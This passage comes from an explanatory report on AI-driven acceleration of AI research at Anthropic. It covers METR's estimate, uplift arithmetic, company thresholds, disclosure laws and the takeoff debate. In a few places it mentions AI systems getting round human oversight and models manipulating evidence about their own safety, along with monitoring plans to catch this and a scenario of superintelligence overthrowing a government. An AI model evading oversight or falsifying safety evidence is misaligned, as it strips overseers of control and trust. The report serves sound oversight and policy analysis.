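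| Time at the faster pace | Uplift needed if r = 1 | Uplift needed if r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Just started | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 3 months | 14 | 9 |
| 6 months | 32 | 14 |
| 12 months | 170 | 30 |

Cotra's tenfold figure is consistent with AI having driven the acceleration for only a few months. If AI labour had doubled the overall pace for the entire year since October 2025, the required uplift would be far above anything Anthropic's staff report. So either AI became the main cause fairly recently, as METR's account of late 2025 suggests, or something other than AI labour also grew.

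The first two steps are just as sensitive to their inputs. The next table is based on the assumptions that AI contributed 80% of the extra pace and that algorithms provided two thirds of the old pace. It leaves out the third step. The exponents 0.3 and 0.7 are the ones Redwood Research considers somewhat plausible.

| Overall acceleration | Labour exponent 0.7 | Labour exponent 0.5 | Labour exponent 0.3 |
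|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 14 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 12 | 59 |

An overall acceleration of 1.3 or 1.4 requires an uplift of about two, close to the 2.1 to 2.5 that Kwa inferred from the growth in Anthropic's code. A twofold acceleration requires a larger uplift than that at any of these exponents. So if METR's central estimate is right, AI is probably helping with a lot besides coding, unless Anthropic's researchers also had much more compute.

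Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold from internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the estimate. But METR's own studies give several reasons to distrust such reports, and the estimate's range is so wide that many other figures would also have seemed close.

### The compute used for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas has a strong incentive to give them more compute to test those ideas. If compute grows in proportion to ideas, some of the acceleration comes from the compute.

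Tadepalli uses Redwood Research's formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company gives them K times as much compute, then research goes

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

times as fast. In proportion to the exponents, labour gets 55% of the credit and compute 45%. Applied to METR's 80%, that leaves 44% for AI and 36% for experiment compute, with 20% for everything else.

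This also changes Cotra's second step. Making research 2.5 times as fast requires a 6.3-fold labour uplift if experiment compute stays on its old path, but only a 2.5-fold uplift if compute also rises 2.5-fold.

Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, points out that the argument also assumes the company can keep adding compute at the same cost. In practice, chips for experiments must be bought or diverted from training and serving customers. The more the cost rises, the less compute the company will add, and the larger AI's share of the credit will be. On Tadepalli's numbers, that share would reach 80% only if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

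According to Barlark, METR expected no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the following twelve months. Tadepalli replies that this may be true precisely because Anthropic can keep adding more compute. One researcher METR interviewed reported being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and no longer on code.

Perhaps METR counted the extra experiments as an effect of AI because they were not worth running until AI made it easy to come up with ideas and write the code. That is a reasonable way to describe what caused the acceleration at Anthropic. But a software-driven explosion would have to continue with compute held fixed, so here the effect of AI labour has to be separated from the effect of extra compute. With a labour uplift of 2.5 and no additional compute, Redwood Research's formula gives research about 1.7 times as fast and an overall acceleration of only 1.4.

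### A single step or a continuing rise

A single unusually good model could also make a year's progress look twice as fast. Suppose the index normally rises by 15 points a year, and one model adds another 14, for a total of 29. That is about the same as the first year of a lasting doubling of the pace. The next year, the index would rise by 15 points if the jump was a one-off, and by at least 29 if the change was lasting.

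Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, is the obvious candidate for a one-off jump in progress. Mowshowitz accepts that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped at Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument is very hard to maintain when Anthropic's internal models are included, because scores kept rising quickly after the jump. Anthropic's earlier estimate of the acceleration was about 1.7, and adding the newer models, including internal ones, raised it to about 1.9.

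Two of the internal models, "Model 2" and "Model 3 Early", add little independent evidence. They have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. dprkay takes each pair to be different versions of the same pretrained model. METR (2026) has since identified Model 3 Early as the version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that it tested before release.

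dprkay also tried fitting a jump and a change of slope together, leaving out Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models. With a jump at Mythos Preview, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Moving the change of slope to ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to use it, made this 1.69. So some continuing acceleration remains even if Mythos was an exceptional jump, but it is smaller than METR's 1.9. These are informal fits to a few noisy points, and dprkay allows that the whole pattern could be noise.

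The evidence on training compute may also be inconclusive. METR's statement that training compute did not grow faster could refer to the overall trend, and one large model could still have benefited from an unusually large training run. Alternatively, Mythos Preview may have been on the trend for training compute while the Opus models released around the same time were well below it. Either possibility would help explain why Mythos Preview scored so much better than Claude Opus 4.7.

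Without the Mythos models, the trend is even steeper, at about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for Mythos. If both trends continued, the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay suggests that Anthropic may be using Mythos to train its Opus models (distillation), which would let them catch up. Part of the continuing rise would then be a delayed effect of the original jump and would end once the Opus models caught up. This explanation is only partial, because the newest Opus model, Claude Opus 5.5, is already close to the Mythos trend.

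The timing is another reason for caution. A model can't help develop its successors until researchers have learned to use it, and improvements to pretraining then take months to show up in scores. Mythos therefore cannot explain an acceleration that began in October 2025. METR answers that non-AI factors probably mattered more at first and AI matters more now. dprkay takes a similar view, estimating an acceleration of about 1.5 for much of 2026 and about 2 more recently. If that is right, the pace is still rising, as it would be if the feedback loop were getting stronger.

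Public data had already shown what was probably an earlier acceleration. In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the measures, including ECI and METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration. It seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released its first such model in September 2024, well within METR's baseline period. METR's figure of 1.9 is therefore an acceleration relative to a baseline that already included the start of the earlier one.

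### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Even a lasting doubling of the pace wouldn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because Anthropic was also adding staff and compute.

One way to test the loop is to ask how much research effort AI adds for each point that the index rises. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration at about 15% per point if r is 1 and 7% if r is 2.1. If AI took Anthropic's labour uplift from 1 to Cotra's 10 over the 29 points gained in the past year, it added

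10^(1/29) ≈ 1.08,

or 8% per point. (This treats AECI points as equal in size to ECI points.) The economists got 9% from the earlier staff estimate of a fourfold gain over 16 points. Cotra's uplift is much larger, but so is the rise in the index, so the verdict is the same: enough if r is 2.1 and too little if it is 1.

The result changes if nearly all the uplift came after April. The index would then have risen by only about 14.5 points while the uplift went from 1 to 10, which is growth of 17% per point and above both thresholds. Anthropic could largely resolve this uncertainty by publishing a consistent measure of uplift for each model since 2025, because even an accurate figure for the present alone doesn't show how quickly uplift rises with capability.

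### What the scores leave out

METR limits its twofold estimate to well-specified tasks and says the connection to broader real-world ability is uncertain. Understanding AI notes in a discussion of METR's time horizons that benchmark tasks are mostly self-contained and easy to check. If Anthropic trained its models more on such tasks, AECI could rise faster without an equal gain in their ability to choose research problems.

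METR's separate pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's models included a little open-ended work. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks. METR also had access to the model for ten working days and gave it three kinds of task: open-ended research with a written report, tests of conceptual reasoning, and a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly.

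METR found that the next version, Mythos 5.2, was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, based mostly on the contest and on information from Anthropic. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. It made these observations in September, before it had finished its longer assessment.

Uneven progress of this kind would slow the feedback loop if judgement became the bottleneck. METR expects no such bottleneck within a year, but the published scores cannot test that expectation because they measure so little of this judgement.

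Rising scores also make the index less precise. On a benchmark that follows the formula above, going from 97% to 98% implies a capability gain about ten times as large as going from 50% to 51%. When scores are near the ceiling, a few wrongly marked answers can therefore shift the estimate a lot. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Two weeks later, Kinniment and colleagues reported that METR is also finding it harder to measure the research abilities of public models.

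### How much weight the redacted evidence can bear

METR writes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. How much more depends on the claim.

METR's estimate of the pace of progress rests mostly on the published scores. Its range, in which 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising, is wider than the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 from AECI alone. METR evidently could not use the redacted evidence to narrow the estimate, although Mowshowitz reads METR as hinting that this evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the published scores do. A reader could accept a figure between one and three without relying on anything redacted.

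Outsiders have much less evidence for judging AI's 80% share and the absence of bottlenecks. As Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it. The 80% is an informed guess by people who saw the data, and another group with the same data might have guessed 50%.

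There are some reasons to trust METR's account. METR described each important redaction in general terms, disclosed the job offer and published conclusions that Anthropic might not have welcomed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, disagreed with Anthropic by judging it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

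But METR also needs Anthropic's cooperation for future work, and it acknowledges that it could lose access to companies by criticising redactions. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since details of how it improves its algorithms would help competitors. The company could address both concerns without publishing anything by showing the full evidence to a second group of evaluators, who would estimate AI's share themselves before seeing METR's estimate. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the unredacted report.

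## Thresholds and reporting rules for AI research automation

The leading AI companies write their own tests for whether their feedback loops are closing, and they, not an outside body, judge when they have met them. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. It based this on forecasts about future models, and outsiders cannot see most of those forecasts.

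### Anthropic's test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The July version gives two ways to meet the threshold for AI research. One is a test of ability: Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at up to about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

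- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, and twice the fastest such rate it has sustained over at least three model generations.
- Automation of research or engineering is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to hiring, compute or general productivity.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

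A footnote explains what doubling the rate of progress means. If training compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. At twice the rate, two such years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain.

This standard is demanding for software. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which would take three years at the ordinary rate of threefold a year. If research speeds up with the square root of labour, as Cotra assumes, tripling the pace requires a ninefold labour uplift, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

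The third condition comes closest to testing whether the acceleration would sustain itself, but the policy gives no way to measure it. A company could also meet all three conditions while its staff and compute were growing, so meeting the threshold doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating without that growth.

### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic's August risk report covered its models up to 15 July. It said publicly that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to SiliconANGLE, the company was less confident than before that it was below the threshold. Anthropic was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the 2025 speedup, but thought its models had become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

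METR thought "less than two" understated the acceleration, since it had calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any available measure of progress.

METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, but did not conclude that it had. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

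Anthropic's later estimates came in system cards, the documents that accompany its models. Mowshowitz quotes a speedup of at least 1.5 from the card for Claude Opus 5.5, in late September, and about 1.7 from the card for a Haiku model. The wording in Anthropic's securities filings changed faster than these numbers:

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original filing | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
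| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. This rule makes sense because a faster trend shows up in test scores only after the research behind it is over, so a company that waited for the scores would apply its safeguards late.

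But outsiders can't easily check whether a threshold has been met when the judgment rests on expected acceleration. Zinner points out that the filing names no future models and gives neither a size nor a date for that acceleration. METR saw forecasts for a future model, but Anthropic redacted them. Four days before the filing, Cotra had reached a similar verdict, arguing from METR's published findings that the acceleration already observed was enough to meet the threshold.

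### What crossing the threshold requires

Anthropic does not have to stop or slow its research after crossing the threshold. Its older policy included a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but the company dropped it in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

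Anthropic's current plan consists of safety work to be done alongside the research:

- ambitious research projects on protecting its systems against the best-resourced attackers
- an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and has AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems
- systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and tendencies, including studies of the model's internal workings
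- internal attempts to get round its safeguards that find more weaknesses than the participants in its bug bounty programmes do together
- public risk reports on all of this, with at least one outside reviewer

Anthropic had finished part of this list before it declared the threshold met. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October it completed its goal for internal safeguard testing, after comparing an automated system with several months of bug bounties on its biological weapons filters.

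The policy's recommendations for the whole industry go much further. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even malicious employees with full access, including the chief executive, could not use its systems to cause a catastrophe. It should also argue that its models do not have dangerous goals, using evidence that the models could not have manipulated. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally.

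The most immediate consequence is therefore more monitoring and disclosure. Both could still matter a great deal, because AI systems that do most of the research might also produce much of the evidence about their own safety.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* separates acceleration from automation.

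| Threshold | Test of ability | Test of pace | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replaces all research scientists and engineers, within a factor of five in cost | Twice as fast | The rate without significant AI help |
| OpenAI: High | As useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant | None | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI: Critical | A superhuman research scientist agent | A new model generation in a fifth of the time, for several months | Progress in 2024 |
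| Google DeepMind: acceleration | None | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates |
| Google DeepMind: automation | Does all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost | None | Human teams |

OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of how long a model generation would take at the Critical pace, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. A company moving twice as fast as in 2024 would take ten weeks, which would meet Anthropic's test of pace but fall well short of OpenAI's.

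OpenAI's High level could come much sooner, because AI could be a useful assistant to every researcher without speeding up overall progress much. The later Critical level has a stricter consequence than anything in Anthropic's current plan, because OpenAI's April 2025 framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

Google DeepMind gives no number for acceleration, so it can decide what counts as substantial. Even a number leaves some freedom, as the choices behind Anthropic's factor of two show.

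### How the baseline, the measure and the cause can decide the answer

METR's own central estimates can pass or fail Anthropic's test, depending on the baseline. Set the old pace at 1 and the present pace at 2, with AI responsible for 80% of the increase. Against the old pace, progress has doubled. But without AI the pace would now be 1.2, because other causes account for the remaining 20%. Compared with that rate,

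2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7,

which is below the threshold. The policy asks for a doubling against both the fastest earlier rate and the rate Anthropic would expect without AI. If the expected rate includes today's hiring and other improvements, Anthropic would need a pace of 2.4 to pass.

The result depends even more on how analysts fit the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports two estimates that Anthropic made from its own capability index when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Placing the change of pace at Claude Opus 4.5 gives a rise in growth from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, which is just below the threshold. Placing it one model later, at Opus 4.6, gives a rise from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28, which is more than twice the threshold.

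The higher figure was based on very few models after the break, and the next model didn't support it. A comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 scored only about 1 point above the old trend, while Mythos Preview had scored 5.8 points above it. Whether someone saw a jump therefore depended on whether they tracked the best available model or only the Opus line. METR's later data make a lasting change more likely than this early evidence did.

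The test for the cause is much looser. AI's role only has to be "plausible" and "substantial", and Anthropic gives no number for either. METR's 80% would surely qualify. Tadepalli counts extra experiment compute separately and attributes 44% to AI labour, and whether that is enough is debatable. The choice of accounting matters for judging an explosion, because an acceleration that needs ever more compute could stop when the compute runs out.

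A company could reduce its own room for judgement by specifying in advance the index, the baseline period, how it treats unreleased models and the minimum share for AI. It could also publish the results under the main alternatives. Anthropic has partly done this by specifying three model generations and giving a worked example. It also reworded the threshold in April, after readers said the earlier language about doubling was unclear.

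### Leading and lagging indicators

A capability index lags behind research progress because it rises only after researchers have found an improvement, trained a model with it and tested the result. Noise in the scores adds a further delay. Suppose the pace doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, and even a well-measured model's score could be off by two points either way. The errors in two models' scores could then add up to four points, and the extra progress takes more than three months to reach that size. Until then, comparing the two models might not reveal the change.

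External review adds to the delay. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but not Mythos Preview, which already existed. METR's review of the August report came 113 days after the last date it covered. At the recent pace of about 29 points a year, Anthropic's models would have gained about nine points in that time.

METR (2026) asked Anthropic in May to report more leading indicators, which change while the research is still going on. The table sorts some candidates by when they change.

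| Indicator | When it changes | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Split of research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers | As the company reorganises its research | Whether AI labour is replacing people or needs more experiments to be useful |
| How researchers spend their time | As AI takes over tasks | Which work still depends on people |
| Share of research that AI leads, 26% at Anthropic in August | As AI takes over tasks | The spread of automation, though not its effect on speed |
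| Date on which most researchers can use a new model | Before release | The length of a development cycle |
| Algorithmic efficiency, alongside staff and compute | After successful experiments | The pace of software progress for given inputs |
| Capability index | After training and testing | The overall pace |
| Cases of AI systems getting round human oversight | At any time | Whether people still control the research, whatever its speed |

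The first row is the spending split that Cunningham and colleagues want companies to release. Like the measures that Chan and colleagues propose, it has no threshold for raising an alarm.

Leading indicators come early because they measure inputs, but a company can spend ten times as much on AI researchers and get little for it. The most useful evidence would be a sequence in which AI takes over more of the research, then algorithmic progress speeds up with the same staff and compute, and then the models improve faster. If AI took over more of the research but algorithmic progress didn't speed up, the company would have automated its research without strengthening the feedback loop much.

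More data may not produce agreement. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found existing evidence insufficient for forecasting research automation and favoured more transparency. It also warned that people with different assumptions could interpret the same new data differently. For example, a rapid early acceleration would not surprise someone who expects a late bottleneck.

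### What the law requires on internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to covering AI that a company uses only in its own research. Its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of their models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

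SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by its outcome, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so faster AI progress does not itself count. A company whose pace of AI progress had doubled would have to mention this only if it considered the doubling relevant to its assessment, and the summary would go to the state, not the public. Anthropic's own policy sets a higher bar for catastrophic risk, reserving the term for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and the company addresses SB 53 in separate documents.

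New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent danger. If AI research accelerates steadily, there is no obvious moment when such a reporting period would begin.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider when they assess systemic risks, and it asks them to assess risks throughout a model's life. But the EU's AI Office receives the full report on a model around the time the model goes on the market. By then, the company may already have used the model for months to improve its successor.

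Some models never reach the market. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that in August, Anthropic had no plan to release "Model 2", an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best Mythos model. Anthropic still disclosed the model in its risk report.

None of these rules requires a company to report how fast its models are improving, how much of its research is done by AI, or when it starts using a new model to develop the next one. The public learned that Anthropic considered its threshold met because the company had to describe its risks to investors before a planned share sale. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A private company with no plans to go public would not have had that duty to investors.

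### Anthropic's November delay

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow the improvement of AI. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay.

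The forecasting group AI Futures Project modelled the six-week delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or at most half a day per week of waiting. Such a small gain is plausible because other companies keep working during the delay and Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research, so its January run can start with better algorithms than a November run would have had. The six weeks may still be useful for the security work itself.

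As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This adds to the generation time, which is how long each trip round the feedback loop takes. In Burtsev's formula, with a reproduction number of 1.5 and a generation time of half a year, small improvements grow at most 2.25-fold a year, and the wait lowers that limit only to about 2.1-fold. With a generation time of one month, it would lower the limit from about 130-fold to 28-fold a year. The rule would therefore have its largest effect when an explosion was already under way, provided Anthropic still followed it. It would not delay better algorithms or tools that researchers can use with a model they already have.

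## The dispute over fast and gradual takeoff

METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic has doubled, but this doesn't establish whether an intelligence explosion will follow. People were arguing about that question long before any AI system could do research, and both sides still base their predictions partly on arguments from 2008 and 2018.

### One system or many firms

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how fast takeoff would be on a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky expected a single AI system to improve its own design and pass from below human ability to far above it in weeks or less. He argued that a few design changes might greatly increase ability, since human brains differ fairly little from chimpanzee brains, yet people can do enormously more. He also expected each gain to help the system find the next one. He thought a gradual takeoff unlikely because it would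 need diminishing returns of almost exactly the right strength, and otherwise progress should "either flatline or blow up".

Robin Hanson, an economist, thought that innovation mostly consists of many small improvements, which firms buy and copy from one another, so no single project should get far ahead. He opened the debate with UberTool, an imaginary company whose tools all help improve one another, and asked whether anyone should invest in it. The next post compared UberTool with the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team built tools for building better tools in the 1960s. The team invented the computer mouse but never outgrew the rest of the industry. Hanson later described the disputed scenario as a "local" explosion, in which a small team with resources that are "tiny on a global scale" finds one big innovation in AI software and quickly overtakes everyone else (quoted in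 Muehlhauser, 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*).

Neither picture fits 2026 very well. Nathan Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* describes two or three laboratories consolidating into an oligopoly, with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. That is more concentrated than Hanson's economy of many firms, but laboratories with thousands of staff and enormous amounts of compute are not tiny teams.

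Yudkowsky's claim that the gradual path is narrow also looks too strong, since growth in staff and chips can keep progress steady, and a loop just above the threshold can take decades to become dramatic. His later *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* makes the question more measurable by identifying the key issue as the returns on reinvesting cognitive work, which is roughly what estimates of r try to measure.

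### How quick a "slow" takeoff can be

In 2018, Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. World output now grows by about 3% a year, a rate that doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has ever had.

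The table shows two invented paths that both end with a one-year doubling.

| Year | Growth in a slow takeoff | Growth in a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 18% | 3% |
| 3 | 22% | 4% |
| 4 | 28% | 5% |
| 5 | 50% | 10% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Output after six years | 6.1 times | 2.5 times |

On the slow path, output doubles over the first four years. The economy changes earlier and by more than on the fast path, where almost nothing happens until year 6.

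Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a slightly weaker AI system should exist before any very powerful one, and people's use of it would already have changed the economy. The best reply is that if a company replaces its best model every few months with a much stronger one, the weaker systems have no time to spread through the economy before the powerful one arrives.

Christiano now estimates a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that apart from the timing, the world Christiano now describes is close to the one he might have described in 2016. World output is nowhere near doubling in four years. If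 such a system arrived within a year and soon made output double in a single year, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own test.

### Naam's case for a weak loop

Ramez Naam, a futurist known for early forecasts of cheap solar power, makes a detailed case for gradual change in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI and expects "incredibly rapid" progress by the standards of nearly any other technology. But he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. The essay appeared on 27 September 2026, more than five weeks before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which provides new evidence on some of its arguments.

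**Real research is harder than benchmarks.** Naam grants that AI is superhuman in some narrow fields, but argues that this is weak evidence of how well it does ordinary research work. His best data come from a November follow-up. For the best model available on 1 September, an extrapolation from benchmarks gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own research tasks and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

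Naam lists three objections to this comparison: the capability index may be a poor basis for extrapolation, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some of the tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could matter a lot when the required success rate is as high as 80%. If nobody could do 15% of the tasks, an AI system would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. An 80% requirement may also be stricter than research needs, because a company can try again when a test catches a failure. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. But attempts by the same model are not independent, and METR found that GPT-5 always failed at some tasks.

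This argument has held up well since November. METR's finding of a twofold acceleration applies to well-specified tasks, and the models did poorly in its tests of less structured research.

**Large increases in code output produce much smaller increases in the pace of AI progress.** Kwa estimates that an eightfold rise in code makes progress about 1.4 times as fast, which supports Naam on this point. Those who expect a fast takeoff can accept this and still cite METR's index, because it measures the models themselves and so already reflects any gains lost between writing code and improving a model.

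**The claim that there is no sign of acceleration** has fared worst. METR's central estimate is that the pace has doubled, and in April Epoch AI had found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration. Naam could still say, correctly, that nobody has seen *runaway* acceleration, but that leaves open what happens next. He can also fairly say that outsiders cannot check METR's most important evidence, and he calls Anthropic's redactions "irresponsible".

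**Progress needs exponentially more resources.** Naam expects that better AI may be needed just to keep up the present pace. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) describes related work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last.

Rising costs are compatible with an explosion, though. If r is 1.39, keeping software growing at the same rate after it doubles takes

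2^(1/1.39) ≈ 1.65

times as much research labour. But the better software also supplies twice as many AI researchers, so progress accelerates even though each improvement costs more. With the chess estimate of 0.83, the company needs 2.3 times as much labour and gets only twice as much, so progress slows. Rising costs therefore say little until someone compares them with how much extra labour the improvements supply. Garicano and Imas also fit a model of the feedback loop, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

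**The loop is 5 to 10 times too weak.** Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at 15% more research effort per index point if r is 1, and 7% if r is 2.1. These thresholds show what would have to be true for the loop to be this weak. The table applies three possible labour uplifts to the 16 points that Anthropic's models gained between early 2025 and mid-2026.

| Labour uplift over 16 points | Growth per point | Strength needed, r = 1 | Strength needed, r = 2.1 |
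|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2.1% | 7 times the present loop | 3.3 times |
| 2.1 times, from Kwa's simplest model | 4.7% | 3.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 times, as staff reported | 9% | 1.7 times | already strong enough |

Naam's range is thus about right if r is 1 and AI has made researchers only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. Most estimates of the productivity gain at Anthropic are now higher. Naam relies on figures from OpenAI, where AI may help less or where the measure of what AI can do alone may be stricter. A feedback loop that is two or three times too weak would not yet drive an intelligence explosion, but a few more model generations could close that gap.

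Smith also mentions a follow-up in which Naam argues that large groups of AI agents are less effective than many people believe. If he is right, having millions of AI researchers would be less valuable. The agents that Wen and colleagues ran did tend to pursue the same few ideas, though giving each agent a different direction helped.

### Is AI research like mathematics?

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws the opposite conclusion from AI's uneven abilities. Earlier that year, he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. He now expects AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and systems at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

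The change of mind came largely from AI's progress in mathematics, from failing at four-digit sums in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful mathematical questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI companies need these abilities much less than mathematicians do. Mathematicians want to understand, whereas a company mainly wants a training method that works, and it can test whether one does.

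Patel's example is the transformer. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented it two years earlier, because much of what they needed was already known. A persistent system that combined ideas from neighbouring fields might have found it. This is a good argument that AI research has missed opportunities, but hindsight makes the search look easier than it was. The transformer's advantage is also fairly small in small training runs, so a system that relied on them could have missed it.

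*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study that tested open-ended research more directly. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design and run their own studies without seeing the papers, and the people who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they did poorly at choosing hypotheses and deciding what evidence would settle the question, and they kept going when an approach had clearly failed.

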